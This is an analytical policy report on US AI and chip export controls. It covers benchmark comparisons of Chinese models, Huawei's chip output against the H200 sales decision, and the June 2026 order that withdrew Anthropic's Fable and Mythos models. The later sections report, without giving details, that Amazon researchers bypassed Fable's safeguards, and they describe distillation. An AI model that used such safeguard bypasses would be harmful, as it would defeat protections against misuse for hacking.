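The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026) is more elaborate. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so DeepSeek could hardly have trained on their answers. CAISI then used a method from educational testing that assumes each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from zero to one. Fitting this formula to the results gives each model one score, and every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task.

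DeepSeek's V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Those scores imply that V4 has about a 7 percent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had published, V4 looked comparable to models about two months old.

The two sets of results could both be accurate. V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, where every model scored close to the maximum. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its selection more trustworthy than a developer's. But it gave the five fields equal weight, and someone who cared mostly about mathematics would reasonably report a smaller gap. The formula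 also rests on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability, which fits V4's uneven results poorly.

A model's scores also depend on how testers run it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this model, from another Beijing company, scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that the company had supplied. CAISI used the prompt, and it also tested the leading American models with some safeguards switched off to find the most they could do. The comparison therefore describes the capability available to American laboratories, and ordinary customers may get somewhat less.

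Outsiders can't repeat the private tests, so they have to trust CAISI, whose independence is in dispute. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Howard Lutnick that one CAISI head had been ousted after four days and another had resigned after three months. Khanna also cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments, and asked why it no longer published results on Chinese censorship. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking included such results, but those on V4 and GLM-5.2 did not. Leaving out censorship results doesn't make the other scores wrong, and Khanna did not identify any altered scores in the letter.

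### One model, two headlines

The case of Kimi K3 shows how a narrow test can become the basis for a general claim. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, covered only hacking. K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the two institutes called the results preliminary. Lutnick then announced that the report showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", without limiting the claim to hacking.

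A week earlier, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had drawn the opposite conclusion from K3's rankings on Arena, an evaluation platform where K3 had beaten leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks cited the same ranking while warning that America could lose the race. Lutnick's claim fits the broad Epoch index better, but he could not have learned that from a hacking test.

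The main estimates of the gap in months differ less than these headlines did. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's testers thought they had slightly underestimated the open models because they had not tuned their set-up for them.

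| Model or period | What the testers measured | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | 2 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall ability | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | UK AISI |
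| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 | UK AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

By December the gap appeared to have widened. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 4 in January. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks. But the gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

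Cost comparisons have also shifted. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Huxiu reports that by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, while a newer GLM model cost $5.08 and scored lower. These figures cover different models and tasks, so an official who had learned in the summer that Chinese models were cheaper would need to ask which models and tasks that claim covered.

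### What DeepSeek's release showed in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that its arrival wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Many people took the release to mean that a Chinese company had matched OpenAI for less than $6 million.

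The $5.576 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million H800 chip-hours used to train V3 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said the total left out earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

The published hours are plausible. Epoch AI lists V3's training at 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly a third of an H800's 16-bit maximum, which is an ordinary rate. Readers mistakenly compared the cost of one training run with everything American companies were spending on staff, experiments and data centres.

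Estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock caused similar confusion. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which would have implied large-scale evasion of the controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they were roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. That mixture has a total TPP of about 390 million, half that of 50,000 H100s, and Nvidia could have sold most of it legally at the time. Both estimates are consistent with DeepSeek's figure, because a company can own many more chips than it uses for one run.

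Opponents of the controls argued that R1 had shown them to be futile or even counterproductive. MIT Technology Review, for example, suggested that sanctions were pushing Chinese firms to become more efficient. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued instead that chip controls mattered more than before, because V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older and its low cost roughly continued an existing trend. Supporters could also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

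The low training cost was not evidence of whether the controls were working. A talented team would try to use its chips efficiently if it had too few, but also if it had plenty and wanted to save money. The H800s were better evidence about one rule, the link-speed test that BIS dropped in October 2023, since Nvidia could sell them to China only because of that test.

The choice of measure also changed how advanced DeepSeek looked. On Epoch's index, R1 scored between two OpenAI models, one released about four months before it and the other about one month before. By training compute, it looked much further behind, because Epoch estimates that R1 took about a fifth as many operations to train as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. But compute was a poor guide to performance here, since xAI's Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much as R1 and scored about the same.

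DeepSeek's later models provide a better test of whether it could keep up. In December 2025 its V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, a level Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached about eight months earlier. DeepSeek had fallen further behind since R1, as supporters of the controls would expect if it was short of chips. But R1 came out just after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, when a capable follower could catch up quickly, so the gap might have grown somewhat even if DeepSeek had had unlimited chips.

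## Foreign availability: Huawei's chips and the H200 decision

Refusing to sell a chip achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere. The term for this in American export law is foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, as GAO summarised it, goods had foreign availability if a restricted country could get them without restriction from outside the United States, in comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective.

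Officials have to assess chip quality and quantity together because total computing power is the product of the two. Suppose Chinese buyers want a million restricted American chips, and a Chinese company can make 100,000 chips that are each 60 percent as fast. The company can replace 6 percent of the missing computing power. Officials who hear only one of these figures may overestimate China's capacity, either by taking the 60 percent to mean that China already has more than half of what it needs or by taking the 100,000 chips as a sign of a thriving industry.

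Whether the foreign supply of chips is sufficient to defeat an export control depends on the control's purpose. A few thousand foreign chips might defeat a control meant to keep an army from running one targeting program, but they would hardly affect one meant to slow a whole country's AI industry.

### The supercomputer decision of 1996

In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed export controls on what were then called high-performance computers. The rules measured performance in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), an earlier metric similar to TPP. Civilian buyers in 50 countries, including China and Russia, could now buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers there needed one for computers at 2,000 MTOPS and above.

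The administration relied heavily on a 1995 study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from researchers at Stanford University. The researchers concluded that American machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and impossible to control, and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. They argued that two years after a model went on open sale, owners would be replacing it, and the maker might no longer know where the old machines were. They also argued that trying to control such machines would cost too much and make export controls less credible.

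GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, reviewed the decision in 1998. Its auditors interviewed the study's main authors, read classified briefing slides and visited computer companies in Europe and Asia. The National Security Council refused to show them the analyses behind the final decision.

The auditors found no data to support the claim that the machines were uncontrollable. The researchers had said that a model becomes hard to track once enough units are sold, but their estimates of that number ranged from 200 to several thousand. They had called the cost of preventing leaks intolerable without estimating it. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS if machines twice as powerful were already beyond control.

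The auditors then looked for foreign suppliers and found few. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Two of the three Japanese competitors reported no sales to the group of countries that included China, and the third gave no usable figures. One German company had made several sales to that group, and a British company had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had controls similar to America's. China's own computers were thought to reach about 2,500 MTOPS, although China had announced a 13,000-MTOPS machine. A Chinese buyer who wanted 7,000 MTOPS therefore probably had to buy from an American company.

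Commerce and Defense had also asked the researchers to assess how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. They did not do so, and their principal author said this was because the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. Yet scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how such computers could help a country design nuclear weapons, and Commerce confirmed that this information played no part in the decision. This is a plain case of filtering, because relevant evidence inside the government never reached the people deciding. An Energy Department study finished in June 1998 concluded that the computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other country's, especially if a treaty banned testing. Commerce replied that the department's experts disagreed among themselves, but GAO found no dissent in the study.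 GAO reported in a companion review that the government had still not worked out what particular countries could do with the machines for military uses other than nuclear weapons.

Commerce's main defence was that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that the relevant test in open markets was worldwide availability, from any maker. GAO pointed out that Commerce had told Congress only months earlier that effective controls depend on "setting control levels above foreign availability". The Defense Department said that the Stanford study was one of many sources and that it had considered the security risks. GAO had reviewed all four sources that officials named and found that they cited only the Stanford findings consistently. Defense supplied no new documents to show how it had considered the risks.

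Commerce had a point that a licence requirement does less good if computers are reaching China anyway, even if they are American. The researchers were also right about the trend. GAO rated an ordinary personal computer of 1998 at 408 MTOPS, so about 17 of them had the nominal power of a 7,000-MTOPS machine, though linking them would waste some of it. But leaks and foreign competitors call for different remedies. A government can try to stop leaks, for instance by requiring manufacturers to build machines that buyers cannot upgrade, which GAO wanted studied. It can do much less about a foreign company with a good product. The phrase "widely available" covered both problems, so a reader could easily mistake weak enforcement for foreign competition.

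### What officials reportedly concluded about Huawei

On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced a smuggling case involving the same chips, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Most of the public information about the reasoning comes from unnamed people. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump had concluded that the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with them, and had weighed the views of security hawks.

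John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, quoted more of Bloomberg's account in a letter to Howard Lutnick four days after the announcement. Officials had reportedly focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. They had also reportedly used estimates that Huawei would make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026, up from previous output. Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence and analysis behind the decision.

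If this account is accurate, the officials considered both the quality and the quantity of Huawei's chips, though their conclusions are open to doubt. The Stanford researchers did not consider both for foreign suppliers.

### How many chips Huawei could make

Six months earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Congress a far lower figure. He testified on 12 June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that capacity would be "at or below 200,000". He added that the United States should not have "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

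Nvidia gave the government a much higher estimate. In a report that The Wire China has reviewed, the company said Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell a million in 2025. Nvidia expected SMIC, which manufactures for Huawei, to have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026 and to be producing several million of the weaker 910B by 2027. Nvidia warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand".

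Nvidia's report contained no new modelling of Huawei's capabilities and took its figures from think tanks, SemiAnalysis, news reports and Wall Street firms such as Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. An official who heard the same number from Nvidia and from a bank might have thought that two sources agreed, when both were repeating one estimate. The report did not compare the performance of Huawei's chips with that of Nvidia's, so it covered only the quantity half of foreign availability. Nvidia declined to discuss the report with The Wire China, but a spokesperson said that leading Chinese models tuned for Chinese hardware proved the country could build competitive systems. Those models are some evidence about quality, but they don't show how many such systems Huawei can supply. It is not publicly known whether the officials who settled on "a few million" relied on Nvidia.

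Two other sets of estimates provide context for these numbers. One is in *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg report published by Gulf News, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans. The other is in *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire, a former official who helped design the chip controls and opposes the H200 sales. He used a middle estimate and a deliberately high one.

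| Source | Huawei's output in 2025 | Huawei's output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler's testimony | At most 200,000 chips | |
| Nvidia's report | 1 million chips sold | |
| Gulf News | About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies |
| Officials, as Bloomberg reported | | "A few million" 910Cs |
| McGuire | 400,000 to 800,000 chips | 1 to 2 million chips |
| Epoch AI, looking back in 2026 | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips, including 430,000 910Cs |

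Part of the disagreement may arise because some figures count dies and others count finished chips. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each 910C contains two. The plan for 1.6 million dies in 2026 would have produced 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of memory. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, also from SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called memory "the bottleneck". Anyone who read a forecast of dies as a forecast of chips would have got a number several times too high. Officials could easily have made this mistake, though there is no evidence that they did.

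Huawei also had a stockpile. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, produced nearly three million dies that went to Huawei through a front company, in violation of American controls. A teardown found TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C. Such chips don't fit the legal definition of foreign availability well, because the parts were restricted and Huawei can use each of them only once. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies chip policy, asked The Wire China why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself. As in 1996, a leak in the controls looked like a foreign source of supply.

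The stockpile may also explain why Kessler's figure now looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, four times his maximum. If he meant chips made entirely in China, he may have been about right. But he spoke of Huawei's production capacity, which members of Congress could reasonably have taken to mean all the chips Huawei would have for sale.

### CloudMatrix against NVL72

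SemiAnalysis compared the two systems in April 2025, and Moolenaar relied on its work. The table uses SemiAnalysis's figures for one system of each kind. The last two rows also use Epoch AI's 2025 totals of 800,000 chips for Huawei and 4.5 million for Nvidia, with the simplifying assumption that each company put all its chips into these systems.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 | Huawei's figure divided by Nvidia's |
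|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | 780 | 2,500 | 0.31 |
| 16-bit speed per system (quadrillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power per system (kilowatts) | 560 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Speed per kilowatt (quadrillion operations per second) | 0.54 | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Systems that a year's chips would fill | 2,080 | 62,500 | 0.03 |
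| Speed of all those systems (quadrillion operations per second) | 625,000 | 11.25 million | 0.06 |

Officials who said that CloudMatrix performed as well as the NVL72 were right about the systems as a whole, and in 16-bit arithmetic CloudMatrix is faster. But it uses more than five times as many chips, spread over 16 racks instead of one, and nearly four times as much electricity. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not support natively, the NVL72 doubles its speed to about 360 petaflops and overtakes CloudMatrix.

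The waste of electricity matters less in China than it would elsewhere, because China has been building power stations quickly. Chips are the scarcer resource. SemiAnalysis wrote, in a line that Moolenaar quoted, that "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints." The chip shortage is therefore a problem for a design that saves on engineering by using five times as many chips.

Huawei leads by 1.7 to 1 before output is counted, but multiplying by output puts its total at about 6 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire made the same assumption about Huawei's output, but used TPP and allowed for Nvidia's older chips, and got about 5 percent. For 2026, Epoch AI converts each company's output into the number of H100s with the same total TPP. Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million, so Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's.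 Nvidia's more mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

The proposal, however, was to sell China the H200, which is older and much slower than the chips in the NVL72. On paper, a 910C has 79 percent of an H200's TPP and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. The gap is larger in practice, since DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100. But it is still much smaller than the gap critics usually cite, in which the best American chip is five times as powerful as Huawei's best. The officials' argument about chip quality was therefore better than the evidence reportedly offered for it.

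It was weakest on quantity. The decision concerned how much computing power China would gain, so the H200s should be compared with what China could make, not with Nvidia's worldwide output. McGuire assumed that Nvidia might send three million H200s in 2026, and an H200 has the same TPP as an H100. If Huawei had been about to make three million 910Cs, worth about 2.4 million H100s, the imports would have multiplied that supply by 2.3. On Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100 equivalents, they would have multiplied it by 4.4. Both figures leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers. The high forecast made the sales look about half as important as they would have been.

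Whether this was a distorted assessment depends on what the president was told. If he heard that the two systems performed equally well, but not how many chips each one used or how few Huawei could build, what he heard was true but would mislead a sensible reader. If his staff gave him the whole comparison and he decided that the trade was worth it, he made a choice about risk. Bloomberg's source does not establish which of these happened. The jump from Kessler's 200,000 in one year to "a few million" in the next at least needed an explanation, and an analyst at BIS could have asked for one.

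### The case for selling, and the objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made a fuller public case than the administration did. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* concedes that the 910C is an inferior chip but argues that customers buy systems. Huawei has concentrated on networking, optics and software that make many weaker chips work together, and its planned Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, was to have 6.7 times the processing power of Nvidia's next large system. This account of Huawei's engineering is sound, but McGuire replies that Huawei cannot build many of these machines. Even on his high estimate, it would make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 comparable systems.

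ITIF also argues that China already has plenty of computing power, with about a quarter of global capacity, compared with 44 percent for the United States, and a surplus in its data centres. Moolenaar, citing Epoch AI, put the American share of AI computing power at roughly 75 percent. The figures probably measure different things, since ordinary servers add to a country's computing capacity but are of little use for training large models. The claim of a surplus is also hard to reconcile with ITIF's own statement that Chinese companies strongly wanted the H200. Moolenaar cited a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity so that Huawei's orders came first.

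One argument for the sales is that they would slow Huawei down. Without Nvidia, Huawei has the Chinese market to itself and earns money for research that would otherwise go to an American company. ITIF opposed the US government's 25 percent cut of the revenue because it wanted American chipmakers to reinvest their revenue from China in research. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for its software platform, CUDA, and switching to Huawei's alternative is slow and costly. Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, reports that the White House planned to let approved buyers have chips about 18 months behind the best, close enough to keep them "hooked" on American technology. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes, saw this as a return to an older American policy that let exporters sell older technology as long as the newest stayed at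 home. ITIF adds that after Washington allowed H20 sales in August 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's products. ITIF reasons that if the Chinese government prefers the ban, the ban must be helping China.

Huawei's memory shortage seriously weakens the argument that H200 sales would take revenue from Huawei. A company that sells everything it can make does not lose a sale when a customer also buys from Nvidia. Gulf News described a persistent shortage of Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI expects memory to limit output until about 2028. Until then, H200s would mostly add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's chips. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist, also argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that Beijing "buys today to learn today" and does not intend to remain dependent. The argument about software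 holds up better against both objections, because a programmer who learns CUDA this year will find it harder to switch in 2028, when Huawei may have more to sell.

Officials reportedly argued that selling the H200 posed less of a security risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. They also thought that too few H200s would go to China to matter, but Albergotti reports this as their answer to fears that Chinese firms would compete with American cloud companies abroad, not as a point about the army. A defender of the sales could add that the Chinese army can take what it needs from Huawei's output before any company gets a chip. If a control is aimed only at the army, a few hundred thousand Huawei chips may well be enough to meet the army's needs. Michael Horowitz, also writing for CFR, notes research showing that the army is actively seeking Nvidia chips, which suggests that it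 does not consider Huawei's good enough. Most of the objections, however, concern broader aims. McGuire argues that older chips in large numbers can train leading models, and that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The administration had not announced a limit when it made the decision, though the January 2026 rule set one. As in 1996, the published accounts describe no study of what the Chinese military would do with the machines, although a classified one may exist.

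These arguments do not fit together well. If Huawei's systems were comparable and plentiful, Chinese companies would have little reason to buy H200s, and the sales could not slow Huawei. If H200 sales were too small to help Chinese companies compete abroad, they would probably also be too small to take much business from Huawei. A more consistent argument would be that Huawei is not yet a match for Nvidia but soon could be, and that the United States should accept a stronger China now in return for a more dependent one later. That is a reasonable position, but it treats China's added computing power as a drawback worth accepting, whereas the reported reasoning was that the drawback would be small.

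### What has happened since

Very few H200s reached mainland China in the first half of 2026, and Beijing was the main obstacle. In January it reportedly approved purchases of 400,000 but told companies to buy only when necessary, according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market*. In April Lutnick said Nvidia had not sold any, and blamed Chinese officials who wanted to keep investment in their own industry. Kessler told a House committee in July that a very small quantity had shipped, although BIS had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion, as Legis1 reports. In August the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, but most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

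By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The same article cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to run those models on Chinese chips. If the whole stockpile entered mainland China, it would add computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

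Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. The sales made up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the period. They were also worth much less than the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Spread over that many chips, $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 each, so Nvidia probably recorded most of the stockpile in other quarters or has not recorded it as sold.

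Beijing's limits on H200 imports can be read in different ways. In December 2025, White House officials told Albergotti that such limits would show that the Chinese government also thought imports would weaken the drive for home-grown chips. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. The officials' reading looks stronger now that Beijing has admitted so few H200s for most of a year, though it could still be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

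Prices are better evidence of whether China had enough chips. By the end of October, AsiaOne reports, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission, worth over $35 billion at list price. Companies with plenty of comparable Huawei chips would not behave like this. Growing demand for AI services explains some of the rise in prices, but it also means that China needs more chips than it did in 2025.

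Huawei has grown quickly without reaching the forecast that officials reportedly used. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches what Huawei was said to expect and lies in the middle of McGuire's range. Only about 430,000 of them are 910Cs, compared with the "few million" in Bloomberg's account and the 600,000 that Huawei had planned. Half are the new 950PR. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of these, which was expected to fall short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The 950PR is slower at arithmetic than the 910C and has half its memory bandwidth. So although Huawei's chip count rose by almost 90 percent, the computing power it produced rose by only about 40 percent if all its 2025 chips were 910Cs.

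The claim that H200 sales would slow Huawei remains untested because so few of the chips reached China. ITIF had warned that an American ban would leave Huawei with most of the Chinese market. Huawei did have most of that market in 2026, but only because the Chinese government was keeping Nvidia out.

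## Judging the risk of exporting a model

Nvidia's H200 chips piled up in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld import approval. Officials have no comparable place to stop a model. A customer in Seoul can use one that runs on computers in Virginia, and a thief can copy its weights without removing the originals. To judge the risk, officials first have to establish what the person abroad would get.

### Three routes abroad

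Most foreign customers get only online access. They send a prompt, and the developer's computers run the model and return an answer. The developer keeps the weights and can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. The risk depends on who the users are, what the model will do for them, and how well its safeguards work.

A transfer of the weights is far more serious. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the weights and architecture together are the entire working model. Whoever has both can run it unobserved and without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. An assessor therefore needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, how well the developer protects the files, and whether the recipient has enough chips to run them.

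In distillation, a customer collects a very large number of a model's answers and trains another model on them. The customer never has the original model's weights and may copy only some of its abilities. Some of the evidence of distillation is in the developer's usage records, and the rest is in the customer's training data, which the developer cannot see.

A finding that one route poses little risk is weak evidence about the others. For example, even strong protection against theft does not prevent distillation, and a test of online safeguards does not measure what a thief could do with the weights.

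The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled some model weights as well as chips, but not online access to models. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS had long treated online access as outside its authority. A note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS did not already have it.

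### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to 12 companies so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from unnamed sources. The government approved a list of 111 further organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

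That release came on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

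Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, and shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an is-informed letter. The letter required Anthropic to have a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

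Lutnick relied on one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record on the models' hacking abilities gives that concern a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

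### What officials said they knew

Egan (2026) pointed out in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that three days after the order, the government had published neither the letter nor its reasons. Bloomberg published the letter the next day. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from a social media post by David Sacks and from unnamed officials, who gave several different explanations.

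Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a secondhand account, reports instead that Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment. It also cites a White House official who said that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". If the NSA confirmed that the technique worked, that was useful, but it did not show that the technique gave an attacker anything new.

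Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave a more alarming explanation. According to Nolan's (2026) summary in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but it was unclear what evidence supported the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. If the suspicion was well founded, it would have been the best reason for an emergency order, but it is also the reason that outsiders are least able to check.

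Other officials blamed the company's attitude. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official said Anthropic's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. A developer's attitude is relevant if it means the developer will be slow to fix the next fault, but it does not make the model more capable. The administration had also been in a dispute with Anthropic since early 2026 over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls, and no public evidence establishes a connection.

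Jassy had told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all leading models worried him, but the order covered only Anthropic's. An official told Axios this was because no other model exceeded the level Mythos had reached. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that other laboratories also offered models with advanced hacking abilities, and that the administration should restrict those too if it thought such limits lawful and necessary. Settling this disagreement would take a comparison of the models without their safeguards, and officials did not publish one.

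### What one bypass shows

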